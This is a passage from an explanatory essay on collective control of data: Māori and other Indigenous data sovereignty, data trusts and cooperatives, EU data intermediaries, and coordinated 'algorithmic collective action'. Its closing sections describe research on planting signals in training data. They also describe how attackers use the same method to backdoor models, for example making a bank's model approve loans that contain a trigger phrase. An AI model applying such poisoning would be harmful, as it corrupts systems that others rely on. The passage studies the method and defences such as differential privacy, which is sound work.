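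A label on data is useful only if it stays attached when the data is copied. In 2025 the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards, published a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data, meaning where it came from and which people it relates to. If such a record had accompanied the Nuu-chah-nulth samples, a scientist in Oxford could have seen that the donors had agreed only to arthritis research. However, the standard is voluntary, and a scientist who saw the record could still have used the samples for other research.

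### Te Hiku Media and the Māori language

Māori base their claim partly on the Treaty of Waitangi, which many of their chiefs signed with the British Crown in 1840. Its Māori text promises them authority over their taonga, or treasures. *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (Mahelona, 2022) links the treaty to AI. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates breaches of the treaty, agreed that the Māori language was a taonga. The government only partly followed the tribunal's recommendations, which are generally not binding. But a later claim over the radio spectrum used for 4G phones led to funding for speech recognition research.

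Some Māori are wary of the word "ownership". *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports on a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig, who describes information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own. Māori call this kind of guardianship kaitiakitanga.

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five iwi (tribes) in the far north of New Zealand, has turned the idea into a licence. It needed recordings to train software that transcribes Māori speech. According to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, more than 2,500 people signed up in ten days and read over 200,000 phrases aloud, for a total of more than 300 hours of speech. In the licence, Te Hiku promised them that it would use the recordings only for the benefit of Māori. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*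 adds that contributors keep ownership of their data and that the licence prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Te Hiku's terms for its transcription service also forbid customers to use the service to build Māori data sets or language models. Te Hiku has refused companies' offers to buy the recordings (*IKTRACE*, 2026).

Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) gives the software's accuracy as 92% for Māori and 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. So a small organisation can collect data on its own terms and still build something useful. The figures do not show whether the licence has stopped anybody from misusing the recordings.

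Large companies can avoid the licence by getting data elsewhere. OpenAI trained Whisper, its speech recogniser, on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including Māori. Te Hiku's evaluation, linked from its page *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*, called Whisper "another case study in Colonisation". One complaint is that outsiders profit from a language that schools once punished Māori children for speaking. Another is that outsiders' models can be bad at it. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on schools in Hawaii, notes that language models mistranslate traditional Hawaiian stories and omit the mark for a consonant that changes the meaning of words. If learners rely on such models, the mistakes could spread into a language with few fluent speakers to correct them.

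Independence from technology companies is also a matter of degree. A team led by Te Taka Keegan at the University of Waikato has built a synthetic Māori voice and is talking to three iwi about becoming its guardians, instead of releasing the model publicly. Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Google gave the project money without conditions. Another company donated a year of computing. Even if the iwi have full authority over who uses the voice, they may need outside funding to keep it running after that year. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which companies advertise language models as "sovereign" or as a way to preserve cultures while continuing to extract cheap labour from data annotators.

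Governments and the UN have so far issued more advice than rules. At a panel on AI held by the UN's expert mechanism in July 2026, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact urged the mechanism, in *EMRIP19 Agenda Item 8* (2026), to issue specific guidance that respects Indigenous data sovereignty. The Cherokee Nation, which has more than 450,000 citizens, has gone further within its own jurisdiction. A task force it convened in late 2024 recommended governance committees and a questionnaire for companies that want to sell it AI, which the nation can require them to complete because it is the customer.

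### Evidence that collective control helps

Institutions that have adopted these principles are much easier to find than studies of what happened next. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *The Future of Genomic Justice for Marginalized Communities* (2024) cites interviews from 2012 in which the chairs of research ethics boards said that the Havasupai case had made them think more about cultural sensitivity. Because these interviews are about the chairs' attitudes, they are only weak evidence that any tribe was safer.

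The best examples come from research that communities wanted. *Indigenous Genomic Databases* describes a cooperative study with the Gitxsan First Nation in British Columbia, whose members were dying suddenly of heart problems unusually often. The researchers identified a gene variant that disturbs the heart's rhythm, so doctors can now test relatives and treat those who have it. In Ontario, First Nations have an agreement with ICES, the institute that holds the province's health records, under which researchers need First Nations approval to study their people as a group. Research under this agreement has led to detailed reports on diabetes. After the Arizona case, it is easy to imagine people refusing to take part without collective consent, though neither example proves that the work would have failed without it.

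Control can also improve the data. The Heiltsuk Nation, also in British Columbia, uses cameras and AI to count salmon as they swim through weirs it builds to a traditional design. UBC's guide reports that the counts are much more accurate than the government's preseason forecasts, and First Nations use them to decide how many fish to catch. A salmon count is not personal data, but an error in it could deprive a community of much of its food.

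Refusing to take part in research can also harm a group. The Navajo Nation stopped genetic research on its land in 2002, and Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that the moratorium was still in place in 2024. The moratorium protects the Navajo from a repeat of the Havasupai case but leaves them out of research that might lead to better treatments. *Perspectives on Genetic Research* puts Indigenous people at less than 0.05% of participants in genetic studies worldwide, though they make up about 6% of the world's population. Sovereignty lets the Navajo government weigh these risks for itself, but a Navajo patient with a rare inherited disease may still miss out on better treatment because of its decision.

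### Who speaks for the people

Collective consent needs someone who can give it. According to Burger's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009), about 200 Havasupai then lived away from tribal land, but they could at least vote or complain to a council that everyone recognised. A clinic in a large American city may treat patients from dozens of tribes, whose governments could not all review every study. *Governing Our Data on Our Own Terms* (Baysa, Lopez and Fred) describes how an urban Indigenous organisation governs its data by Indigenous values. Such an organisation can set conditions for the records it holds, but it cannot consent for a tribe.

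The San of southern Africa are a harder case, because they live in several countries and have no single government. In 2010 researchers published genetic data from four elderly San men in Namibia, who had consented on video because they could not read. Three universities and Namibia's health ministry had approved the work. San organisations protested that nobody had asked them. Kabata questions whether they had the standing to object, since one of them represented only the San of South Africa, and a study there found that people made their own decisions without consulting it. But the consent discussion was in English, which the four men did not understand, so individual consent was not a reliable safeguard either. In 2017 San leaders issued a code that requires community approval for research, but it is still unclear who could give that approval across the region.

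Members of a people may also disagree with their leaders. The usual safeguard is to require consent from both the council and the individual, so that the council cannot give researchers a member's blood without that member's agreement. This protects members who want to stay out of a study better than those who want to join. A member who lives on tribal land may have to travel to a city hospital to take part in a study that the council has rejected. Councils can also unjustly deny people membership. The Cherokee Nation spent years trying to exclude descendants of people whom Cherokees had enslaved, until a federal court ruled against it in 2017. Data sovereignty does not resolve such disputes, and it gives whoever wins them control over more information.

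These weaknesses are real, but states share them. National governments decide what the census asks, often over the objections of minorities, and few people conclude that nobody should govern it. For a people with an elected council, the better remedy is probably to let dissenting members appeal within the community and keep their individual rights.

### Data already public, and facts that others can infer

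People and institutions outside Indigenous communities hold most Indigenous data. Anthropologists, churches and governments collected it for generations, often without consent, and libraries have since put much of it online, where AI companies can copy it. Copyright rarely helps the communities, because it has often expired, and where it has not, it usually belongs to whoever made the recording rather than the person who sang. A company that trains a model on the Passamaquoddy songs despite their labels would ignore the community's wishes but might not break any law.

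Labels can still influence institutions that want to behave well or fear bad publicity, such as museums and universities. Labels are least effective against a program that collects millions of pages without checking for them. To change that, legislators would have to make the labels' terms binding on anyone who uses the data, or companies would have to agree to filter out labelled material. Neither measure would remove what existing models have already learned.

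A people that kept all its own data secret still could not prevent some inferences about it. Genetic and archaeological evidence from across the Americas strongly supports the conclusion that the ancestors of Native Americans came from Asia. Scientists would reach that conclusion about the Havasupai even if no Havasupai had ever given blood. Collective consent therefore gives a people control over what its members contribute and over research on its land, but not over what others can infer from other sources. This limits the protection, but it also answers the complaint that data sovereignty would let tribes censor science, because refusing to supply blood for a study does not stop anyone from investigating the same question another way.

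### Groups with no government

The communiqué on CARE mentions interest in applying the principles beyond Indigenous peoples, and cites articles on genetic research with Roma people in Europe and on data about vulnerable communities in wartime. Three of the four principles would transfer fairly easily. A geneticist who studies Roma families can share the benefits with them, account for how the data is used and put the families' wellbeing first.

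The principle of authority to control is hard to apply when no single body can decide for the whole group. Roma live in many countries and belong to many associations, none of which can bind the others, so a researcher could approach one after another until one agrees. A funder could make this harder by requiring researchers to consult several associations, without having to decide which of them represents the Roma. But consultation is weaker than consent, because researchers can proceed even if the associations object.

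The council of a town of 10,000 could ask the health department not to publish the town's illness rate, or to publish it only on condition that insurers do not use it to set prices. But the council could not banish the insurer, and unlike an Indigenous people, the town has no recognised right of self-determination to cite when the national government overrules it. An algorithmic group, such as applicants whom a model rejects because of how they scroll, has no governing body to consult.

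## Data trusts, cooperatives and coordinated action by data subjects

Applicants whom a model rejects because of how they scroll have no council to represent them, but they could appoint someone to act for them. In a data trust, an independent trustee manages data or data rights for a defined set of beneficiaries. Supporters hope that thousands of people acting through one trustee could get terms that none of them could get alone.

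Suppose 5,000 couriers want a say over the records that a delivery app keeps of their trips and pay. In a data trust, they would give control of their rights over those records to a trustee, who would have to use those rights for the couriers' benefit. In a cooperative, they would own the organisation and elect its managers, usually with one vote each. A data union would bargain with the app company for them, as a trade union bargains over wages, and could threaten to have them all withhold their data at once. The couriers would normally have no part in a corporate data-sharing agreement, which is a contract between organisations such as the app company and a city's transport department.

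The categories overlap, since a trust's rules can require the trustee to consult members as often as a cooperative would. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, acknowledges in *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people* that people use the same term for different approaches and different terms for the same approach.

### The bottom-up trust

The legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence set out the most demanding version in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). Members hand their legal rights over the data to a trustee, and the data can stay where it is. Under the GDPR, people can ask a company for their data, have some of it moved elsewhere and sometimes have it erased. With these rights, a trustee could send the couriers' trip records to a researcher studying road accidents, or demand that the app company delete them if it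 began selling them to insurers.

The trustee would owe the members undivided loyalty. Trustees can draw a salary but cannot profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with the members'. If members sue, the trustee has to prove that he or she acted properly. The duty of loyalty rules out the app company as trustee. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online companies accept limited duties of loyalty to their users, like those of doctors to patients. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a company cannot be loyal to its users while it has to make as much money as possible from their data for its shareholders.

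They also want people to be able to choose among many trusts and switch between them. One trust might share data freely with medical researchers, another might seek the highest price, and a third might minimize risk. Patients could then decide how they feel about research before they fall ill, instead of signing a form while waiting for a diagnosis.

However, a choice of trusts serves individuals better than groups. If the residents of the town of 10,000 split evenly among four trusts, and three refused to deal with the insurer, the fourth could still sell the insurer enough data to estimate the whole town's illness rate. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the law will have to set some limits for all trusts, but their example, a rule that every trust must share certain health data, would make the town's rate easier to learn.

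The law does not yet give trustees the powers they would need. The GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, but the article that allows this does not mention the rights to see, move or erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that legislators would have to make those rights transferable. The rights also do not cover all data. The right to move data to another company does not extend to credit scores, for example, and none of these rights apply to anonymous data.

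### The Open Data Institute's version

In 2017 the British government commissioned a report that recommended a different kind of data trust, through which organisations that hold data could share it with others that could use it to develop AI (Lau, Penner and Wong, 2020). The government then paid the ODI to explore the idea. The ODI uses the term for any legal arrangement that puts someone independent in charge of looking after data, and adds in its summary of the research that these are not legal trusts.

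Out-Law, a news service run by a law firm that worked on two of the ODI's pilots, reports that the ODI found UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts. A legal report for the ODI had argued that a trust must hold property and that data is not property. Several specialists in trust law disagreed. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, Ben McFarlane points out that solicitors routinely hold bank accounts in trust for their clients, although a bank account is only a right to be paid by the bank. A trustee could hold people's rights against a data company in the same way, provided people can transfer those rights, which McFarlane calls a big "if".

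The definition of a data trust affects whom it serves. In Delacroix and Lawrence's version, the people described in the data are the beneficiaries and can take a disloyal trustee to court. The ODI's trustees also have binding duties, but these trustees serve the purpose of the particular trust, and the beneficiaries may be the companies that supply or use the data.

### What people have tried

The ODI ran three government-funded pilots between December 2018 and March 2019. One, with the conservation network WILDLABS, looked at sharing video and sound recordings to help stop the illegal wildlife trade. Another, with the non-profit WRAP, concerned food waste. The third, in the London borough of Greenwich, considered data from parking sensors, car clubs, electric car charging points and a heating system in social housing. The pilots studied whether a data trust would be useful and how to design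 one, but did not set one up. WILDLABS wanted to go further and was looking for funding.

Most of this data came from organisations and had little to do with the privacy of any community. The heating data was an exception, because an energy supplier could use it to learn how a whole estate heats its homes, and charge everyone there accordingly, without looking at any one flat.

A more ambitious plan failed in Toronto. In 2017 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won the right to plan a new waterfront district and promised up to $50 million for the planning. To calm fears of surveillance, it proposed a "Civic Data Trust" in 2018, which it later renamed the Urban Data Trust. The trust would have decided who could collect data, including anonymous data, in the district's streets, parks and other shared spaces. It would have had no members and would not have been a trust in the legal sense.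 Ann Cavoukian, a former privacy commissioner of Ontario, resigned as an adviser because other companies would not have had to remove identifying details when they collected data. In October 2019 Sidewalk Labs agreed to drop the trust and leave these decisions to public authorities. It abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

The Data Trusts Initiative (2021), which Delacroix and Lawrence helped to lead, returned to the idea of individuals pooling their rights. It used charitable funding to support three British pilots, one each for residents of the Devon fishing town of Brixham, families in a Scottish study of babies' health, and patients who had opted out of sharing their doctors' records. More than a million people in England opted out in the summer of 2021, when the health service planned to collect those records centrally. The pilots explored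 what people wanted from a trust and how one might work, but they have not led to a trust that bargains with companies on behalf of many members.

Cooperatives have made more progress than data trusts. MIDATA, a non-profit cooperative founded in Switzerland in 2015, lets people store health data and decide study by study whether to share it. Research projects pay to use its platform. Thousands of people used one of its apps to record hay fever symptoms for researchers. But because each person decides separately, MIDATA is better at helping people contribute to research than at stopping researchers from drawing conclusions about them as a group.

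Uber drivers came closest to forming a data union. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, they requested the records the company used to manage them. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to reveal more about how its software set pay and dismissed drivers, and a court later imposed a penalty of €584,000 because Uber had not fully complied. The drivers had to request their data individually, but the answers could help all of them understand the system.

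That route may become harder. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, which also includes the disputed definition of personal data, would let organisations refuse access requests they can show are abusive, including some made for purposes other than data protection. Netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study found the package would weaken workers' data rights.

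### Registered intermediaries in the European Union

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 created an official category for neutral data intermediaries. An intermediary can charge for connecting people or companies that have data with those that want it, but it cannot use the data for its own profit and must keep this service legally separate from its other business. According to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Data intermediation services providers*, the act recognises three types of intermediation, one of which is data cooperatives.

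The European Commission's register listed 33 intermediaries in eight countries in May 2026, including twelve in France and ten in the Netherlands. Registration is little evidence that an intermediary can protect a group. One of the two in Spain, Beyond the Scope, collects people's documents on jobs, taxes and debts so that lenders and others can check them in real time, according to the Spanish government's data portal (Datos.gob.es, 2026). The service may save a borrower some paperwork, but it does not limit what lenders learn about borrowers in general.

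The act also lets non-profits register as "data altruism" organisations, which collect data that people or companies donate for purposes such as medical research. In March 2025 the European Commission listed only one, Datalog, an association in Barcelona that collects data about city life, for instance to study energy poverty.

Under the Commission's Omnibus proposal, data intermediaries could choose whether to register, and those that did would no longer need a separate legal entity for the service. Data altruism organisations would have fewer reporting duties. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), so the present rules will remain for now. Less paperwork might attract more intermediaries, but the proposal would give them no power over what companies infer about people who never signed up.

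### When membership is large enough

A trust controls only its members' data, and a company can often learn about them from other people's data. If 9,000 of a town's 10,000 residents joined a trust, an insurer could still survey the other 1,000, as with the health survey that 9,000 residents refused to answer. If those 1,000 are typical, the insurer could tell whether the town's illness rate was 10% or 12% about 85% of the time. The trust would need 9,900 members to lower that to about 63%.

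Secrecy is even harder in a larger population, because the accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the number of people outside the trust, not their share of the population. If 99% of people in a country of 10 million joined a trust, the remaining 100,000 would be enough to estimate an illness rate of 12% to within about 0.2 percentage points.

Bargaining can work with far fewer members if the population is small and the company needs records from much of it. Suppose 2,000 people in a country have a rare disease, and a company needs records from 1,000 of them to train a diagnostic model. Once more than half have joined the trust, the company cannot train its model without the trust's agreement. In general, if a company needs n records from a population of N, a trust can block it when it has more than N − n members. A company that needs only 1,000 records from 2 million people with diabetes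 has little reason to negotiate.

Below that level, a trust can only offer to improve a model, which is worth less to a company that already has plenty of data. Adding 10,000 records to 10,000 similar ones reduces sampling error by only 29%.

People who join the trust may also differ from those who do not. Suppose 900 of the town's 1,200 ill residents join, but only half of the 8,800 others do. Among the 4,700 people outside the trust, 6.4% are ill, so an insurer that surveys them will estimate an illness rate about half the true rate of 12%. The trust has distorted the estimate with just over half the town as members.

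But 17% of the members are ill, and an insurer that discovers this from its claims could charge members more. The insurer might easily know who the members are. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that users could tell a website which trust they belong to, so that the trust's terms would apply. If a trust mainly serves people with one illness, this would reveal what its members may want to hide.

### Who represents everyone else

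A trustee's loyalty to members can harm non-members. Suppose a trust promises to earn its members as much money as possible, and an insurer offers to buy their health records for a study of coffee drinkers. The study would raise premiums for people like Gertrude, who never joined. The trustee has no duty to her, and turning down the money for her sake might breach the duty to members. In Viljoen's example, one man harms strangers by giving a company a picture of his tattoo. A trust could harm strangers in the same way, but as a well-organised group.

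Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only people who already understand data will join trusts. As one remedy, they consider enrolling everyone in a publicly funded trust by default, as some countries do with pensions, and letting people leave or switch. They recognise that this is paternalistic and want regular reminders and reviews. Default enrolment would increase membership, since people rarely change a default, but it would not bind a company that had trained its model on data about people in another country.

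The ODI's looser version has an advantage here. Out-Law quotes the ODI as saying that trustees should consider "other stakeholders affected by its use", who could include people outside the trust. Toronto's Urban Data Trust would have gone further, because its rules would have applied to a place, so visitors would not have had to join. A public body of this kind can in principle protect everyone in a district, but unlike a trustee it may have no duty to put them first. If its members are not elected, residents may also have no way to replace them.

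### Steering a model together

People can also try to influence a model by coordinating the data they supply, which computer scientists call algorithmic collective action. In a campaign called DeclineNow, for example, American couriers urged one another to refuse any DoorDash delivery that paid less than $7, hoping the company's software would learn to offer more.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in 2023. If a collective controls a share α of the training data, the model learns from a mixture:

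training data = α × the collective's data + (1 − α) × everyone else's data.

In one strategy, members of a group plant a signal in their data. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, give the example of job applicants who all add the same formatting tag to their résumés and link it to a skill such as "Python developer". If enough of them do it, a model trained on the résumés learns to associate the tag with the skill, and anyone who uses the tag is more likely to be classed as a Python developer. The critical mass is the smallest share of the data that achieves a chosen level of success.

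An algorithmic group could use this method without the help of a government or court, and without the company's consent. But members first have to know that the model exists and find one another. They also need some control over the data used to train it. Job applicants, for instance, can change their résumés but may not control the labels an employer attaches to them.

### How differential privacy weakens a collective

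Solanki and colleagues studied what happens if the company trains its model with differential privacy. In ordinary training, the software repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would change the model, and applies the average change. The private version first shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed limit, then adds random noise to the total. This limits how much one person's record can influence the model, but it also weakens a collective's influence.

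The researchers measure success by how close the model ends up to the one the collective wants, with 0 as a perfect result and larger negative numbers as worse ones. They prove that, with high probability,

success ≥ −(1 − ηB)^T × D − (σC / n) × Γ × Δ.

The first term is the distance the collective still has to pull the model to reach its target. D is the distance at the start, T is the number of steps, η is the size of each step, and B is the strength of the collective's pull, which grows with its share of the data. The second term is the penalty from privacy, where σ sets the amount of noise, C is the limit on each example's influence, and n is the size of the smallest batch. Γ describes how the noise builds up over training, and Δ grows with the size of the model.

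After many steps the first term almost disappears, and Γ approaches 1 divided by B. The penalty is then proportional to the noise divided by the strength of the pull. If a company doubles the noise and nothing else changes, the collective must double its pull to keep the same guarantee. Raising the limit C lets members pull harder but also increases the noise.

The formula gives only a minimum for a collective's success, so it cannot prove that privacy reduces that success in practice. The minimum may be very low for large models, since Δ is more than 3,000 in a network with 11 million parameters. The proof also makes assumptions that favour the collective: that the collective can adapt its data at every step and knows something about how the company limits each example's influence.

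The experiments by Solanki and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained models on résumés, handwritten digits, photographs of objects and records of a bank's marketing calls. As a signal, the simulated collectives put a small dash after every 20 words of a résumé, altered pixels in the images or shifted one number in the bank records. They also relabelled their examples with the answer they wanted, such as "ship" for every photograph. The researchers then added the same signal to test examples and counted how often the model gave that answer.

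The experiments covered values of epsilon from 15 down to 1, with three training runs for each combination of epsilon and collective size. For all four kinds of data, stronger privacy raised the critical mass needed for near-perfect success. The result held under different limits on each example's influence.

Privacy also made some of the models less accurate, as the table shows for the middle of the three limits they tested.

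| Training data | No privacy | Epsilon of 15 | Epsilon of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of objects | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Bank marketing records | 82% | 82% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a company cannot use privacy to stop a large collective without making its model uncompetitive. Their figures support this for the photographs, but much less for the bank records, where the strongest privacy setting reduced performance by only two percentage points. A bank might accept that loss to make its model harder to influence. The researchers found no evidence that any company had adopted differential privacy for this reason, but they note that companies have used privacy as an excuse in other disputes, for example when refusing to give workplace data to workers' representatives.

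Differential privacy does little to hide a town's illness rate because the rate reflects everyone's records. It hampers a collective more because a collective is usually a minority trying to teach the model something that the rest of the data does not support, so its signal is easier to obscure. Organisers have to recruit more people, but they can still succeed. By the rule for group differential privacy, an epsilon of 1 for one person becomes 1,000 for a collective of 1,000 people, which in practice places no limit on the collective's influence.

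Members of a collective may still want some privacy. Couriers who fear dismissal, for example, might join a campaign only if they believe the company cannot identify them. Solanki and colleagues describe a simple model in which a low epsilon makes organising harder and a high one makes members easier to identify, so the best setting for the collective lies in between.

### The case for resisting manipulation

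The same defence also protects the public from people with worse motives. Attackers can plant a signal in the same way the job applicants do, and security researchers call this a backdoor. A fraud ring could teach a bank's model to approve any loan application that contains a certain phrase. Solanki and colleagues cite earlier research showing that differential privacy offers some protection when attackers control a small part of the data, and less as their share grows.

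The training software processes coordinated data in the same way whether the cause behind it is just or fraudulent. Even the job applicants' campaign could hurt others, because an employer might interview people who used the tag and overlook better programmers who had never heard of it. A company given no protection from coordinated data would be exposed to whoever organised best, possibly a rival company or a political party.

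But a rule that only large collectives can influence a model is hardest on minorities, who may be too few to reach the critical mass even if they all take part. It restricts an attacker less if they can create thousands of fake accounts, so differential privacy works better as a defence when the company also checks that its users are real. Minorities would still need another way to change the model, such as a union or trust that can negotiate openly with the company.
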